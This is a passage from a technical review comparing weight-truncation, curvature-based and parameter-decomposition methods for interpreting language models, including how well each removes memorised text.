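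The decomposition was useful but far from exact. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the learned components in place, 2.84 with random removals, and 2.94 with only the components rated above zero. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

Deliberately harmful combinations did much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25.3 after 160. The components therefore do not yet meet the stated standard, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable. No one has run a comparable search on plain truncation, so its apparent successes come from an easier test.

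Learned components are also more promising than individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights and asked a language model to describe when each one mattered. Only 0.4% of the sampled weights in Pythia-70m had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 15% of the nonzero weights in a model trained to have very few nonzero weights.

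### Do the methods agree on memorised material?

Like plain truncation, these methods remove part of a trained matrix and, in their basic form, test the network without retraining it. They differ in what they need besides the weights.

| Method | Basis for choosing what to remove | Needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | Singular values | Nothing |
| Input-weighted truncation | Effect on the layer's output | Sample inputs |
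| Fisher-weighted truncation | Squared derivatives of the task loss | Labelled examples and gradients |
| Low-curvature removal | Strength of inputs and output gradients | Sample inputs and gradients |
| Parameter decomposition | Learned necessity for each input | Sample inputs, gradients and a long training run |

Using data to choose directions also makes some results less surprising, because removing directions with little effect on the average loss should, by construction, be fairly harmless on average text. The informative result is which abilities disappear. Merullo and colleagues also needed known memorised passages to find the layers where their edit worked best.

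Only some of these methods have been tested on memorised material. The compression studies did not separate memorised answers from general ones, and Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies cover behaviours such as choosing pronouns and closing brackets. In direct comparisons, plain truncation and low-curvature removal both eliminate most wrong labels and recited text when the weaker end of the ordering is deleted. This is compatible with Staats and colleagues' claim that memorised labels depend on intermediate singular values, but truncating to 5% of the rank cannot confirm it, because that deletes the smallest components as well as the intermediate ones.

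In OLMo-2 7B, the best plain truncation was in layer 21, whereas the curvature edit was in layers 23 to 25. Either edit alone eliminated nearly all exact recitation, even though it left the other layers intact. This fits the idea that recitation depends on a chain of steps spread over several layers better than the idea that the text is stored in one place.

The orderings by curvature and by singular value can also disagree within a matrix. Before any editing, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different directions. In layer 22, memorised text activated the lowest-curvature half of the input directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the highest-curvature tenth 26% more strongly. The singular directions showed no consistent order, and in the last layer memorised text activated the leading tenth 26% more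 strongly than ordinary text did. They suggest that singular values may happen to track curvature in some matrices, but did not measure the overlap. Calculating how much of each low-curvature part lies in the trailing singular components would show whether the two edits removed the same material.
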